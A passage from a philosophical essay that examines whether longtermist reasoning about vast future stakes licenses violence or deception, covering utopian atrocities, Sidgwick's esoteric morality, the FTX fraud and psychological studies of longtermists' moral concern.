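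By this standard, much of what longtermists do looks harmless. A plague that could kill everyone is a concrete evil, and people can want to prevent it without a blueprint for the distant future. Balwit says that most longtermists deliberately avoid describing a grand future and want later generations to choose for themselves. *Remarks about Longtermism Inspired by Torres's "Against Longtermism"*, a forum reply, accuses Torres of confusing longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism, though it concedes that some early longtermists overemphasised such ideas. Popper's criticism applies better to the longtermists who have given up maxipok and hope to influence which values last.

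The image of a sacrificed generation is also a poor description of neglect. Soviet officials took grain from peasants who then starved, whereas a donor who funds vaccine research takes nothing from the poor. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) acknowledges that MacAskill says many times that we should not sacrifice present generations to an uncertain future. The reviewer objects that refusing to sacrifice people is different from undoing the harms they already suffer, and that MacAskill's approach gives no special reason to attend to the most vulnerable. This objection is serious, and comparisons with the Soviet Union only distract from it.

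### An infinitely good utopia

Steven Pinker's history of violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), gives the clearest account of how a vision of the future might lead to mass killing. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. Pinker asks us to raise the number saved to a hundred million, then a billion, then infinitely many. If everyone in a utopia will be happy for ever, its value is infinite, and killing a few million people to reach it can seem justified. People who know about the utopia and still oppose it then look infinitely wicked, because only they stand in its way.

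Pinker is explaining how utopians come to accept mass murder, and he calls their calculation pernicious. As an ethical argument, the calculation would have an obvious gap. The person on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the others, and the train would have been just as easy to divert if she hadn't been there. But revolutionaries who shoot their opponents use those deaths to get what they want. Many people who would divert the train would not push someone in front of it, so their willingness to divert it doesn't commit them to accepting the killings, however many people they would save.

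Torres finds the same pattern among longtermists. In the New Statesman, Torres writes that the utopian movements that turned violent combined a vision of a future with infinite or astronomical value with a belief that ends can justify means. In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, Torres gives the examples of Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich and the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which Torres says killed over 30 million people. Anders Sandberg, a longtermist interviewed for the same article, answers that any ideology can be dangerous. He says religions have caused wars and the search for social justice led to the Gulag, but he doesn't think that is a reason to give up on justice.

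Torres claims that some ideologies are more dangerous than others, and if that is true, Sandberg's reply is inadequate. But Torres's examples don't establish it. To show that visions of a wonderful future make violence more likely, we would also have to count the movements that had such visions and stayed peaceful, including many campaigners against slavery and for women's votes. The Nazis murdered people they already hated and seized land they wanted for themselves, and most of their motives would have been the same if Hitler had promised a Reich of fifty years rather than a thousand.

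The communist case is more troubling for longtermists, although here too appeals to the distant future played a smaller part than they seem to have. Most revolutionaries expected to see socialism within decades and had great confidence in their theory of history. Suppose that a revolution will kill five million people and, if it succeeds, will save a hundred million from an early death. On a simple count of lives, it is justified only if its chance of success is above 5 percent. A revolutionary who reads some history and begins to doubt the theory might well decide that the chance is lower than that and stop.

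Now suppose that success would also secure 10¹⁶ future lives. The required chance falls to

5 × 10⁶ / 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in two billion. Almost no amount of honest doubt would bring him below that. Historical fanatics were dangerous because they were certain, and humility might have restrained them. Someone who reasons like Häggström's president can be as humble as he likes and still attack. That is the best reason for thinking that astronomical stakes add something to the old danger.

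Balwit concedes that utopian ideologies have led to some of the gravest atrocities in recent history, and calls it an open question whether longtermism is more susceptible to this than other ideologies. She doubts that longtermists will use their philosophy to justify harm, partly because of their character. Many give to charity, and many are vegetarians because they care about animals. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres rejects nearly all of her essay and notes that she worked at the institute that Bostrom ran. Her affiliation doesn't refute her, but her argument from character is weak because plenty of revolutionaries also began by feeling sorry for the poor.

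### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread until it consumed the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found errors in Teller's assumptions, but the physicists went on checking. In a report completed in 1946, Teller and two colleagues concluded that, at any temperature, hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

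It would have been outrageous to test the bomb without doing this calculation. Checking took a few people some time, while a mistake could have killed everyone. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) gives the general rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned the day before the launch that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom Richard Feynman asked during the inquiry estimated the risk at about one in 100.

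Both examples justify caution without appealing to a vast future. The Challenger engineers were trying to protect seven astronauts, and a danger to the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 was reason enough to check the physics. It is harder to say how much risk the physicists should have accepted if their calculations had left some doubt. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the project leader Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project at a risk of about three in a million. Bethe later insisted there had never been a real danger, so we should treat the figure as an illustration.

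At a risk of three in a million, the test would have killed about 7,000 living people in expectation. If the bomb was likely to save a million lives by shortening the war, someone who counted only the living would have accepted a risk of up to one in 2,300. Someone who counted 10¹⁶ future lives would have refused anything above one in ten billion. Compton's figure lies between these limits. If it seems about right, or too lax, then perhaps we give some weight to humanity's future, though far less than a full count of lives would require. But a rule against gambling with other people's lives would also justify a low limit, because the physicists were working in secret and had asked none of the world's 2.3 billion people whether they would accept the danger.

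Price's rule doesn't support the president. Price, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, says that the burden of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is so bad. If the physicists had raised a false alarm, they would have lost a few weeks, but if the president acts on one, he kills 83 million people for nothing, so he needs much stronger evidence than they did.

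### Two wars and two buttons

Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The comparison requires no decision and no estimates of probability. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. To agree with Parfit, we must think that losing those last 80 million, together with everyone who might have come after them, is worse than losing the 7.92 billion.

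Balwit asks readers to picture the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuilding over thousands of years, while the war that kills everyone leaves a barren planet. Parfit thought people could agree with him without being utilitarians. Those who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world also have reason to think that everyone dying would be far worse, because all of these would end. So his comparison is good evidence that the future matters a great deal, even for people who reject the total view.

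It tells us very little about what anyone may do for the sake of the future. Suppose a government could remove a small risk of the war that kills everyone by starting the 99 percent war itself, and that the survivors would recover and have 10¹⁶ descendants. On a strict count of lives, it should do so whenever the risk is above

7.92 × 10⁹ / 10¹⁶ = 7.92 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.3 million. This is Häggström's case with nearly a hundred times as many victims. Someone who shares Parfit's view of the two wars can reject the government's plan without contradiction, because she has only said which outcome is worse.

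In Current Affairs, Torres describes another case without a killing, in which Greaves and MacAskill stand in front of two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would slightly raise the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. If the increase is one in a hundred million, each button is worth a million lives, and Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin but hopes that readers would not. I expect most readers would save the million, but they may do so either because they think creating people matters less than rescuing them or because they distrust tiny probabilities, as people do in Pascal's mugging. The second reason doesn't apply to Parfit's wars, since both disasters are certain, and many people who would save the million may still agree with him about the wars.

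### Which features make the difference?

A case tests the appeal to the far future only if making the future at stake smaller, with everything else the same, would change our judgement of it. It tests the licence objection only if someone also has to do serious harm as a means of protecting that future. The table compares the cases on these points, and on the evidence and authority behind each decision.

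| Case | Probability | Evidence | Who authorises the act | Is harm the means? | Does the far future do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström's Germany | One in a million | An estimate nobody could check | One foreign leader | Yes | Yes |
| Killing heretics | Near certainty, in the killers' view | Religious doctrine | Church and ruler | Yes | No, the souls at risk already exist |
| Revolutionary terror | High, in the killers' view | A theory of history | A party that silences critics | Yes | Seldom, since most expected results within decades |
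| Igniting the atmosphere | Tiny or zero | Physics that colleagues could check | Scientists and officials, in secret | No | Only in deciding how much risk to accept |
| Challenger | About one in 100, according to engineers | Data on cold seals | Managers who overruled engineers | No | No |
| Parfit's wars | Certain | Stipulated | Nobody | No act to judge | Yes |
| Torres's buttons | One in a hundred million | Stipulated | Whoever presses the button | No | Yes |

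The Germany case is the only one in which the far future turns a mass killing from a crime into the recommended option. It is therefore the best analogy for the licence objection. It works against anyone who ranks acts by expected value alone and sets no upper limit on value, but not against a longtermist who accepts a firm constraint against killing. Critics cannot strengthen it by adding the Inquisition and the Terror, because the people responsible for those had too much confidence in their beliefs, and the president has almost none.

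The comparison also suggests what to change when a case seems unfair. If we let the president spend money instead of dropping bombs, the disagreement nearly disappears. American agencies are typically willing to spend about $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, the 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive would justify an $80 billion search for the lunatic. The president would need to count future people only if the threat were much less likely or the search much more expensive, and the disagreement would then be about how much to spend.

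## Does reasoning from vast stakes license deception?

All longtermists will have chances to lie, though few will ever be able to bomb anyone. A campaigner might exaggerate a danger to raise money, or an adviser might hide an unpopular belief from the government that employs her. Greaves and MacAskill's exemption for serious side constraints may not cover such deception, since their example suggests that saving one life can justify a lie.

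### Sidgwick's secret

Sidgwick asked when a utilitarian may make exceptions to ordinary moral rules. He thought that some people could handle complicated rules with exceptions and that others would misuse them, so it might be right to teach different things to each group. It might even be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open, because others would not imitate a secret exception. Although he published this opinion, he thought it would do harm if many people held it, and that a utilitarian should therefore want it to "be kept comparatively secret".

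Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. Williams was referring to this doctrine when he wrote of "Government House utilitarianism".

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's esoteric morality, the view that an act can be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. In one example, a surgeon could kill a patient undetectably and use his organs to save four others. If surgeons were known to do this, people would stay away from hospitals, so a public rule allowing it would be a disaster. But if nobody could find out, this would not happen, and someone who judges each act by its consequences has to approve of the killing.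 They think that accepting esoteric morality helps to explain why consequentialism could be correct even though we disapprove of some of what it implies.

Their opponents hold that a moral principle must be one that people could teach and defend openly. Kant wrote in 1795 that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. The philosopher Brad Hooker defends this publicity requirement in *Publicity in morality*. He judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, so he thinks the surgeon acts wrongly even if nobody catches her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that there are usually strong reasons for openness, and Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, reports that they concede people should use rules to make moral decisions. The two sides still disagree about the rare case in which someone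 is confident that a secret exception would do more good.

Eggleston argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013) that the usual defences of the requirement fail. It does seem odd to reject a theory because of what would happen if people believed it. If a tyrant threatened to burn down a village whenever anyone taught Kant's ethics, Kantians should keep quiet, but the threat wouldn't make Kant wrong.

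Cholbi gives a better reason to object to secrecy. A moral theory requires some people to bear burdens for the sake of others, and they are usually the best judges of how heavy those burdens are. If the theory is secret, they can't point out that someone has underestimated them. Even a utilitarian should worry about this, because secrecy makes mistakes harder to find.

People who defend secrecy are also harder to believe. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer once asked people to give away far more than the 10 percent of income he later proposed as a rough target. Caplan suspects that Singer still thinks people owe much more but conceals it because saying so would alienate listeners. Singer has publicly given an innocent explanation, that a modest request may raise more money than a demanding one, but because he has defended secret exceptions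 in print, he can't easily prove that he isn't making one here.

### What the size of the future does to a lie

Suppose a scientist could exaggerate her findings to win support for a project that makes human extinction less likely. Let *N* be the number of future lives at stake and *g* the increase in the chance of survival if the lie works. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes her, *d* the amount by which exposure would lower the chance of survival, because people would stop trusting such warnings, and *h* the harm to the people she deceives, measured in lives. Treating these as separate effects, lying has the higher expected value if

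*Ng* > *Npd* + *h*,

or, dividing by *N*,

*g* > *pd* + *h*/*N*.

When few lives are at stake, the harm to the people deceived can decide whether the deception is justified. But with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a harm as bad as a thousand deaths adds only 10⁻¹³ to the right-hand side, so it barely affects the result.

Lost trust still matters when the stakes are vast, because it affects the future too. Suppose a lie would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a hundred million, and exposure would lower it by one in a million. Then lying is better only if the chance of exposure is below about 1 percent, however large the future is. Longtermists can therefore deny that vast stakes outweigh any loss of trust. But almost any useful lie will look justified to someone who assumes that lost trust has no effect on humanity's prospects.

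This defence of honesty is still uncomfortable because the decision now depends on the liar's own guesses about whether she will be found out and what would follow. She can also strengthen the case for lying by planning a better cover-up.

### Is moderate longtermism a recruiting device?

Torres accuses longtermists of presenting a moderate view in public to lead people towards a radical one. Much of the evidence comes from MacAskill, whose popular book, *What We Owe the Future*, defends plain longtermism, whereas his paper with Greaves defends the strong version.

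There is some evidence that MacAskill chose the milder version partly for its appeal. In a 2019 forum post on how to define "longtermism", he guessed that many members of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the moderate idea attractive and the strong one much less so, and he gave this as a reason to use the word for the moderate idea. Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023) describes a similar division across the movement, with global poverty prominent in its public material and the far future more important to its core members.

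Longtermists can reply that they published both versions. Greaves and MacAskill put their paper online three years before the book came out, and an appendix to the book distinguishes the two views. In the same forum post, MacAskill wrote that longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted if the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority. If he is right, they don't need to lead readers to a more radical view.

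The charge of lying therefore fails on this evidence. A politician who campaigns for a small carbon tax and says in interviews that she would prefer a larger one is not deceiving anyone, though she would be if she denied that preference when asked. Torres has a better case in complaining that readers of the popular book may not realise how much the stronger view influences the movement's spending. It would be much worse if a charity raised money for bednets and spent it on AI research, but a critic would need the charity's accounts to show that this had happened.

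Torres's suspicion resembles Caplan's and has the same weakness. If every moderate statement is evidence of a hidden extreme view, nothing a longtermist says could count against the charge. But it is reasonable to ask whether longtermists hide their views, because some consequentialists think it can be right to hide what they believe.

### The FTX fraud

The case of Sam Bankman-Fried did most to make these worries concrete. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. He was one of effective altruism's largest donors and said he meant to give away most of his fortune. His foundation's Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, paid for longtermist projects. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a New York jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Prosecutors said he had stolen $8 billion from customers to cover losses at Alameda,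 according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*). Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Associated Press, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He also said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at trial.

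A federal appeals court unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He had argued that the trial judge wrongly stopped him from showing that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The court answered that customers were "defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", however strongly he believed he could return it. On 10 September, he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. He argues in his petition that customers have been repaid with substantial interest and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The Court should decide later this year whether to hear the case. He has also applied for a presidential pardon.

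Some of FTX's investments did very well after its collapse, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that this helped fund repayments to customers. The customers still have a moral complaint, because they had not agreed to the gamble and spent years without money Bankman-Fried had told them was safe. That complaint would now look fairly small if only the final balance mattered. The law of fraud works like a side constraint here, because it condemns the deception whether or not the bet pays off.

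### Double or nothing

Ten months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked whether utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles by their expected value alone. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

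Bankman-Fried asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes, since otherwise people might eventually have settled the second one anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds were real, but he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

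The chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.51ⁿ. Survivors would have 2ⁿ Earths, so the expected number is

0.51ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | about 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 706,000 | about a million | 1.49 |
| 50 | about 1 in 420 trillion | about 10¹⁵ | 2.69 |

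Ten rounds increase the expected number of Earths by 22 percent and almost certainly destroy everything. Another round always raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. But if she never stops, the chance of survival falls to zero, and so does the value of her plan. A gambler with the same odds could avoid this by betting only part of her own money each round. The Kelly criterion, a formula for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run, sets that part at 2 percent.

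There is a respectable argument for taking more risk with donations than with personal spending. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* quotes a podcast introduction that praised Bankman-Fried for this approach. A second billion dollars does little for someone who already has one, so a person spending on herself should prefer a certain $1 billion to a 10 percent chance of $15 billion. A donor can use the extra money to help more people, so she may prefer the gamble, which is worth $1.5 billion on average. The argument works best for a donor who provides a small share of a cause's money. Bankman-Fried provided a large share for some causes, so losing everything would do them more damage. The argument also assumes that the money belongs to the donor.

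His answer to Cowen is not an admission of fraud. Philosophers often defend odd gambles, and Wilkinson defends odder ones without anyone suspecting him of fraud. Strikingly, though, neither he nor Cowen asked whether the eight billion people on Earth had agreed to the gamble.

### Did philosophy cause the fraud?

The best evidence that it did comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. She told the jury he thought utilitarianism couldn't justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. She said that working in this environment had made her more willing to lie and steal. She had earlier endorsed "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage" on a blog, though probably half in jest. She was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame his ideas for her own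 conduct, but her account fits what he told Cowen.

Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried seemed to offer a different explanation in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper, which Vox published. He agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. A utilitarian who thought ordinary moral rules were only for show might have written the same thing, so the messages don't prove some readers' conclusion that he had never cared about doing good.

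Greed explains part of what Bankman-Fried did. The appeals court said he had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" for real estate, political contributions and investments. The real estate is hard to explain as altruism. The political spending is more ambiguous, because he told Cowen that he was funding a group that lobbied for pandemic preparedness and that his brother was heavily involved in it.

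FTX was also chaotic. Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried said in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried high risk approach to crypto*, that his biggest job was probably to stop the company becoming a "shitshow". John Ray, who took over the bankrupt company and had earlier overseen what was left of Enron, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Nobody could have made a careful calculation of expected value from FTX's records. But poor bookkeeping doesn't explain the deliberate lies. Ellison testified that she drew up seven alternative balance sheets for a lender and that Bankman-Fried chose which one to send.

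Traders with no interest in ethics have behaved in much the same way. Nick Leeson hid his losses at Barings and kept increasing his bets until the bank failed in 1995. A trader who will be ruined unless he wins has a selfish reason to keep gambling, because further losses fall mostly on other people. Eugene Soltes, who interviewed convicted executives for *Why They Do It* (2016), found that few had carefully weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes. MacAskill leaned towards this kind of explanation when he looked back on the case in 2024.

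The most plausible conclusion is that the philosophy removed some of Bankman-Fried's inhibitions and gave him and his colleagues a flattering excuse, but that ambition and overconfidence were the main causes of the fraud. There is even less evidence that the size of the future mattered. Ellison described utilitarianism and indifference to risk, and someone who cared only about people alive today could hold both. At sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". That likelihood is the *p* in the calculation about lying, and someone who already wants to lie is poorly placed to estimate it.

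### Honesty for people who accept the stakes

As FTX collapsed, MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned. MacAskill wrote publicly that Bankman-Fried, if he had deceived customers, had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and he pointed to warnings against harmful means in his own book and in work by Ord and Karnofsky. These warnings predated the scandal, so he wasn't inventing a rule to protect the movement's reputation. His response was less convincing as an account of how the movement behaved, because Time reported in 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had told effective altruist leaders, including MacAskill, years earlier that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy.

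Karnofsky had given one of the clearest warnings two months before the collapse, in *EA Is About Maximization, and Maximization Is Perilous* (2022). He takes the stakes seriously, having argued that this could be the most important century in history. But he thinks it is a terrible idea to put everything else aside to maximise one thing unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Nobody has a measure of the good that deserves such confidence, and the measure may leave out something that matters, such as honesty. He thought effective altruists had mostly avoided disaster because they were reasonable people with mixed motives, and he worried about what would happen if they took the maximising idea more literally. Karnofsky helped to build the movement, and his worry is close to Crary's complaint about missing safeguards.

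Karnofsky advises being moderate and respecting a range of values. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to tell a particular lie that seems certain to help.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a person who finds an excellent argument for deception should suspect the argument. He accepts that consequences determine which acts are right, but he thinks evolution has left people with brains that readily mistake their own advantage for the common good. Someone may sincerely believe that he must cheat to gain power because he will use it well, and his ancestors may have prospered by believing such things. Yudkowsky limits the point to humans because a mind without these flaws might be able to trust its own calculations.

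Some invented figures show how this could justify a flat rule against lying. Suppose one tempting lie in a thousand would make the future safer, and people always recognise that one but also wrongly approve 5 percent of the others. They will then approve about 51 lies in every thousand, and 50 of those will be mistakes.

A determined maximiser could reply that one successful lie might be worth fifty failed ones. That might be true if each failure lost people only some savings and a few friendships. But failed lies can also discredit the people who work to prevent disasters. If each failed lie harms humanity's prospects by more than a fiftieth of the amount that the successful lie improves them, it is better never to lie, however large the future is.

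An absolute ban on lying is still wrong when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) therefore suggests that you should not lie when an ordinary, highly honest person wouldn't, and that you should answer with complete honesty if someone sincerely asks in what kinds of situation you would lie. The question must be general so that the answer doesn't reveal where anyone is hiding.

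Sidgwick wanted utilitarians to keep quiet about when they would make exceptions, while Yudkowsky wants them to tell anyone who asks. An FTX customer could have asked Bankman-Fried whether he would ever secretly use deposits if he thought it would do enough good, but someone willing to lie about the deposits might well have lied in reply. The rule therefore offers little protection against a person who treats every promise as negotiable. It is more useful with people who follow it, because others can hear their exceptions and object before anyone acts on one.

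## Does thinking about vast stakes change how people judge and act?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky recommend firm rules because they expect clever people to rationalize bad actions. If appeals to the far future make such rationalizing more likely, the distortion objection could be right even about people whose moral theory forbids lying and killing. The claim that they do is psychological, so evidence can count for or against it.

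### Arguments that can justify anything

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how thinking about vast stakes might distort judgement. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it ends somewhere absurd. Buterin asks how hard it is to use a given style of argument to defend something you had already decided on for other reasons. He compares this test to falsifiability in science, the requirement that a theory rule something out, and says that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing".

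Appeals to the distant future do badly on this test because so little limits what people can claim about it. Someone who wants a large family can say that more people will mean more inventors, and so a better chance of survival, while someone who wants no children can say that a smaller population will put less strain on the planet. Each can correctly multiply 10¹⁶ lives by a tiny probability, but they are free to choose that probability, and neither will live to find out who was right.

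People also use short-term dangers to rationalise decisions. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, and the claim helped to justify a war. If longtermism fails Buterin's test because people can abuse it, appeals to urgent danger fail it too.

I think this reply is half right. Within two years of the invasion, inspectors established that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, which discredited the claim, though too late for the people killed. Nobody can check a claim about the year 12,000 in the same way. But much longtermist work has earlier results that people can check, such as whether a new filter removes viruses from the air. The test therefore counts most against projects that promise nothing observable for centuries.

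The test also measures how easily people can misuse an argument, and a misused argument may still be sound. Buterin therefore aims his remedies at the person reasoning. He recommends holding principles that override slick arguments and avoiding incentives that would distort your judgement. For example, he advises aspiring AI safety researchers not to work for a company that is speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI. A researcher with a job offer from such a company could easily persuade herself that she would do more good by working there.

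Buterin takes his examples from AI, effective altruism and cryptocurrency. These examples show that people reason this way, but not whether those who think about the far future do it more than other people.

### Do longtermists care less about people alive today?

One form of the charge of neglect is easier to test. If concern for the future crowds out concern for the present, people who care most about future generations should care less than others about people alive now. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) looked for this pattern in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, using a reanalysis of an earlier study and five new ones, with 4,032 participants in all. They preregistered the new studies, recording their plans before collecting the data.

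The researchers identified longtermists with a seven-item questionnaire about influencing and protecting the future. Participants answered each item on a scale from 0 to 100 for four dates, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years ahead. Anyone who scored at least 75 for the nearest date, and no lower for the later ones, counted as a longtermist. About a quarter of participants did.

The participants then sorted beings into circles of moral concern, scored from 0 (no concern) to 3 (the most). In one study, the beings included a relative, a murderer and an apple tree, and people rated each as it exists now and as it would exist at three future dates. The table gives the average scores.

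| When the beings exist | Longtermists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| In 100 years | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| In 1,000 years | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| In 10,000 years | 1.74 | 1.25 |

The longtermists showed more concern than everyone else at every date, including the present. They also cared somewhat less about the future than about the present, but the drop was much smaller than for the others.

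Across all six studies, longtermists scored higher than non-longtermists on concern for present beings, by 0.37 standard deviations, and for future beings, by 0.77. A randomly chosen longtermist would show more concern than a randomly chosen non-longtermist about 60 percent of the time for present beings and about 71 percent of the time for future ones. In one study, the difference for present beings was in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant.

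This is fairly good evidence against the idea that caring about distant generations makes people cold towards their contemporaries. But some of the difference may come from how people fill in questionnaires. In one study, the longtermists also scored higher on all nine other traits that might explain their concern for future people, such as seeing things from another person's perspective and thinking about ideal societies. They may be unusually generous and imaginative, or they may give high ratings to anything that sounds admirable. Longtermists in another study described themselves as more attentive to future consequences, but they were no more patient than anyone else when choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later.

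The more serious problem is that nobody had to choose between present and future people. A person can put everyone in the inner circle, but a donor who gives $1,000 to pandemic research can't also spend it on bednets. Torres and Crary object mainly to how longtermists rank priorities, and someone can rank bednets low while caring a great deal about children with malaria.

### When concern is limited

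*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) includes a study that came closer to forcing a choice, in which people divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and the next hundred. People who counted as impartial between generations, by almost the same test that Syropoulos and colleagues used for longtermism, gave more points to the future than others did. That left fewer for the present, so the critics' prediction is correct on this measure.

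The participants were still very far from strong longtermism. On average, they gave the present generation more than half of their points, whereas an equal division would have given it about one point.

Law and colleagues also asked how many future generations people should have in mind when making collective decisions, counting 25 years as a generation. The impartial group's average answer was about 19 generations, and everyone else's was about 9. When the question was about governments, the averages were 14 and 8. Answers varied very widely, so a few very large ones probably raised these averages.

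People qualified for the impartial group by expressing strong concern for people living a million years from now, yet 19 generations is only about 475 years. Evidently, many people think the distant future matters but don't want to plan for it. Law and colleagues compare the answers to a principle, attributed to the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation. That principle covers about 175 years, so most longtermists would consider it far too short-sighted.

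Only an experiment can show whether longtermist arguments change people or merely appeal to those who already agree. Law and colleagues ran one with about a thousand people. Half read a thought experiment from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, in which a hiker breaks a glass bottle on a path where a child will later walk. They then read that harm matters equally whenever it happens and that an untold number of people will live after us. Finally, they wrote a short essay about what they could do to help. The other half read and wrote nothing.

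People who read a standard longtermist argument expressed more concern for each of the next 50 generations, and also for the present one. This is the most direct evidence here against the distortion objection. However, they answered soon after reading that they had a duty to protect future people, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also never had to weigh a small change in the risk of extinction against a life today, which is the kind of reasoning that worries critics.

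### Caring about everyone, and being willing to harm someone

The licence objection succeeds against strict utilitarians, who care about everyone equally and accept harming innocent people when that does more good. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) investigated whether these two attitudes go together in people who are not committed to utilitarianism.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire, measures two attitudes separately. Five items concern "impartial beneficence", or caring about everyone's well-being equally. One asks whether you must sacrifice your own leg if that is the only way to save another person's life. The other four items concern "instrumental harm". *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a later study, lists these items, which ask whether it can be right to harm one innocent person to help several, to torture an innocent person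 to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, to accept innocent deaths as collateral damage, or to use political oppression for a short period if nothing else would secure the people's happiness.

Kahane and colleagues found that, in the general public, impartial concern for other people's welfare ("impartial beneficence") was independent of approval of harming some people for the greater good ("instrumental harm"). People who were more concerned about future generations tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Approval of instrumental harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits.

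If impartial concern and instrumental harm are independent, a movement that recruits people purely for their impartial concern should contain about the same proportion of high scorers on instrumental harm as the public. In a hypothetical case where 20 percent of the public score high, about 2,000 of 10,000 recruits would too. Such recruitment would neither attract people who approve of harm nor keep them out, so Crary's complaint about missing safeguards would still apply.

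Most psychologists used to study utilitarian thinking by asking people whether they would kill one person to save several. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, people who approve of instrumental harm are more likely to say yes, but impartial beneficence is not reliably linked to the answer. These results suggest that most people who count distant lives equally do not find it easy to sacrifice nearby ones, although critics sometimes assume they must. Kahane and colleagues also cite a study in which people who would sacrifice one person to save several were no more likely than others to endorse lies that did more good overall.

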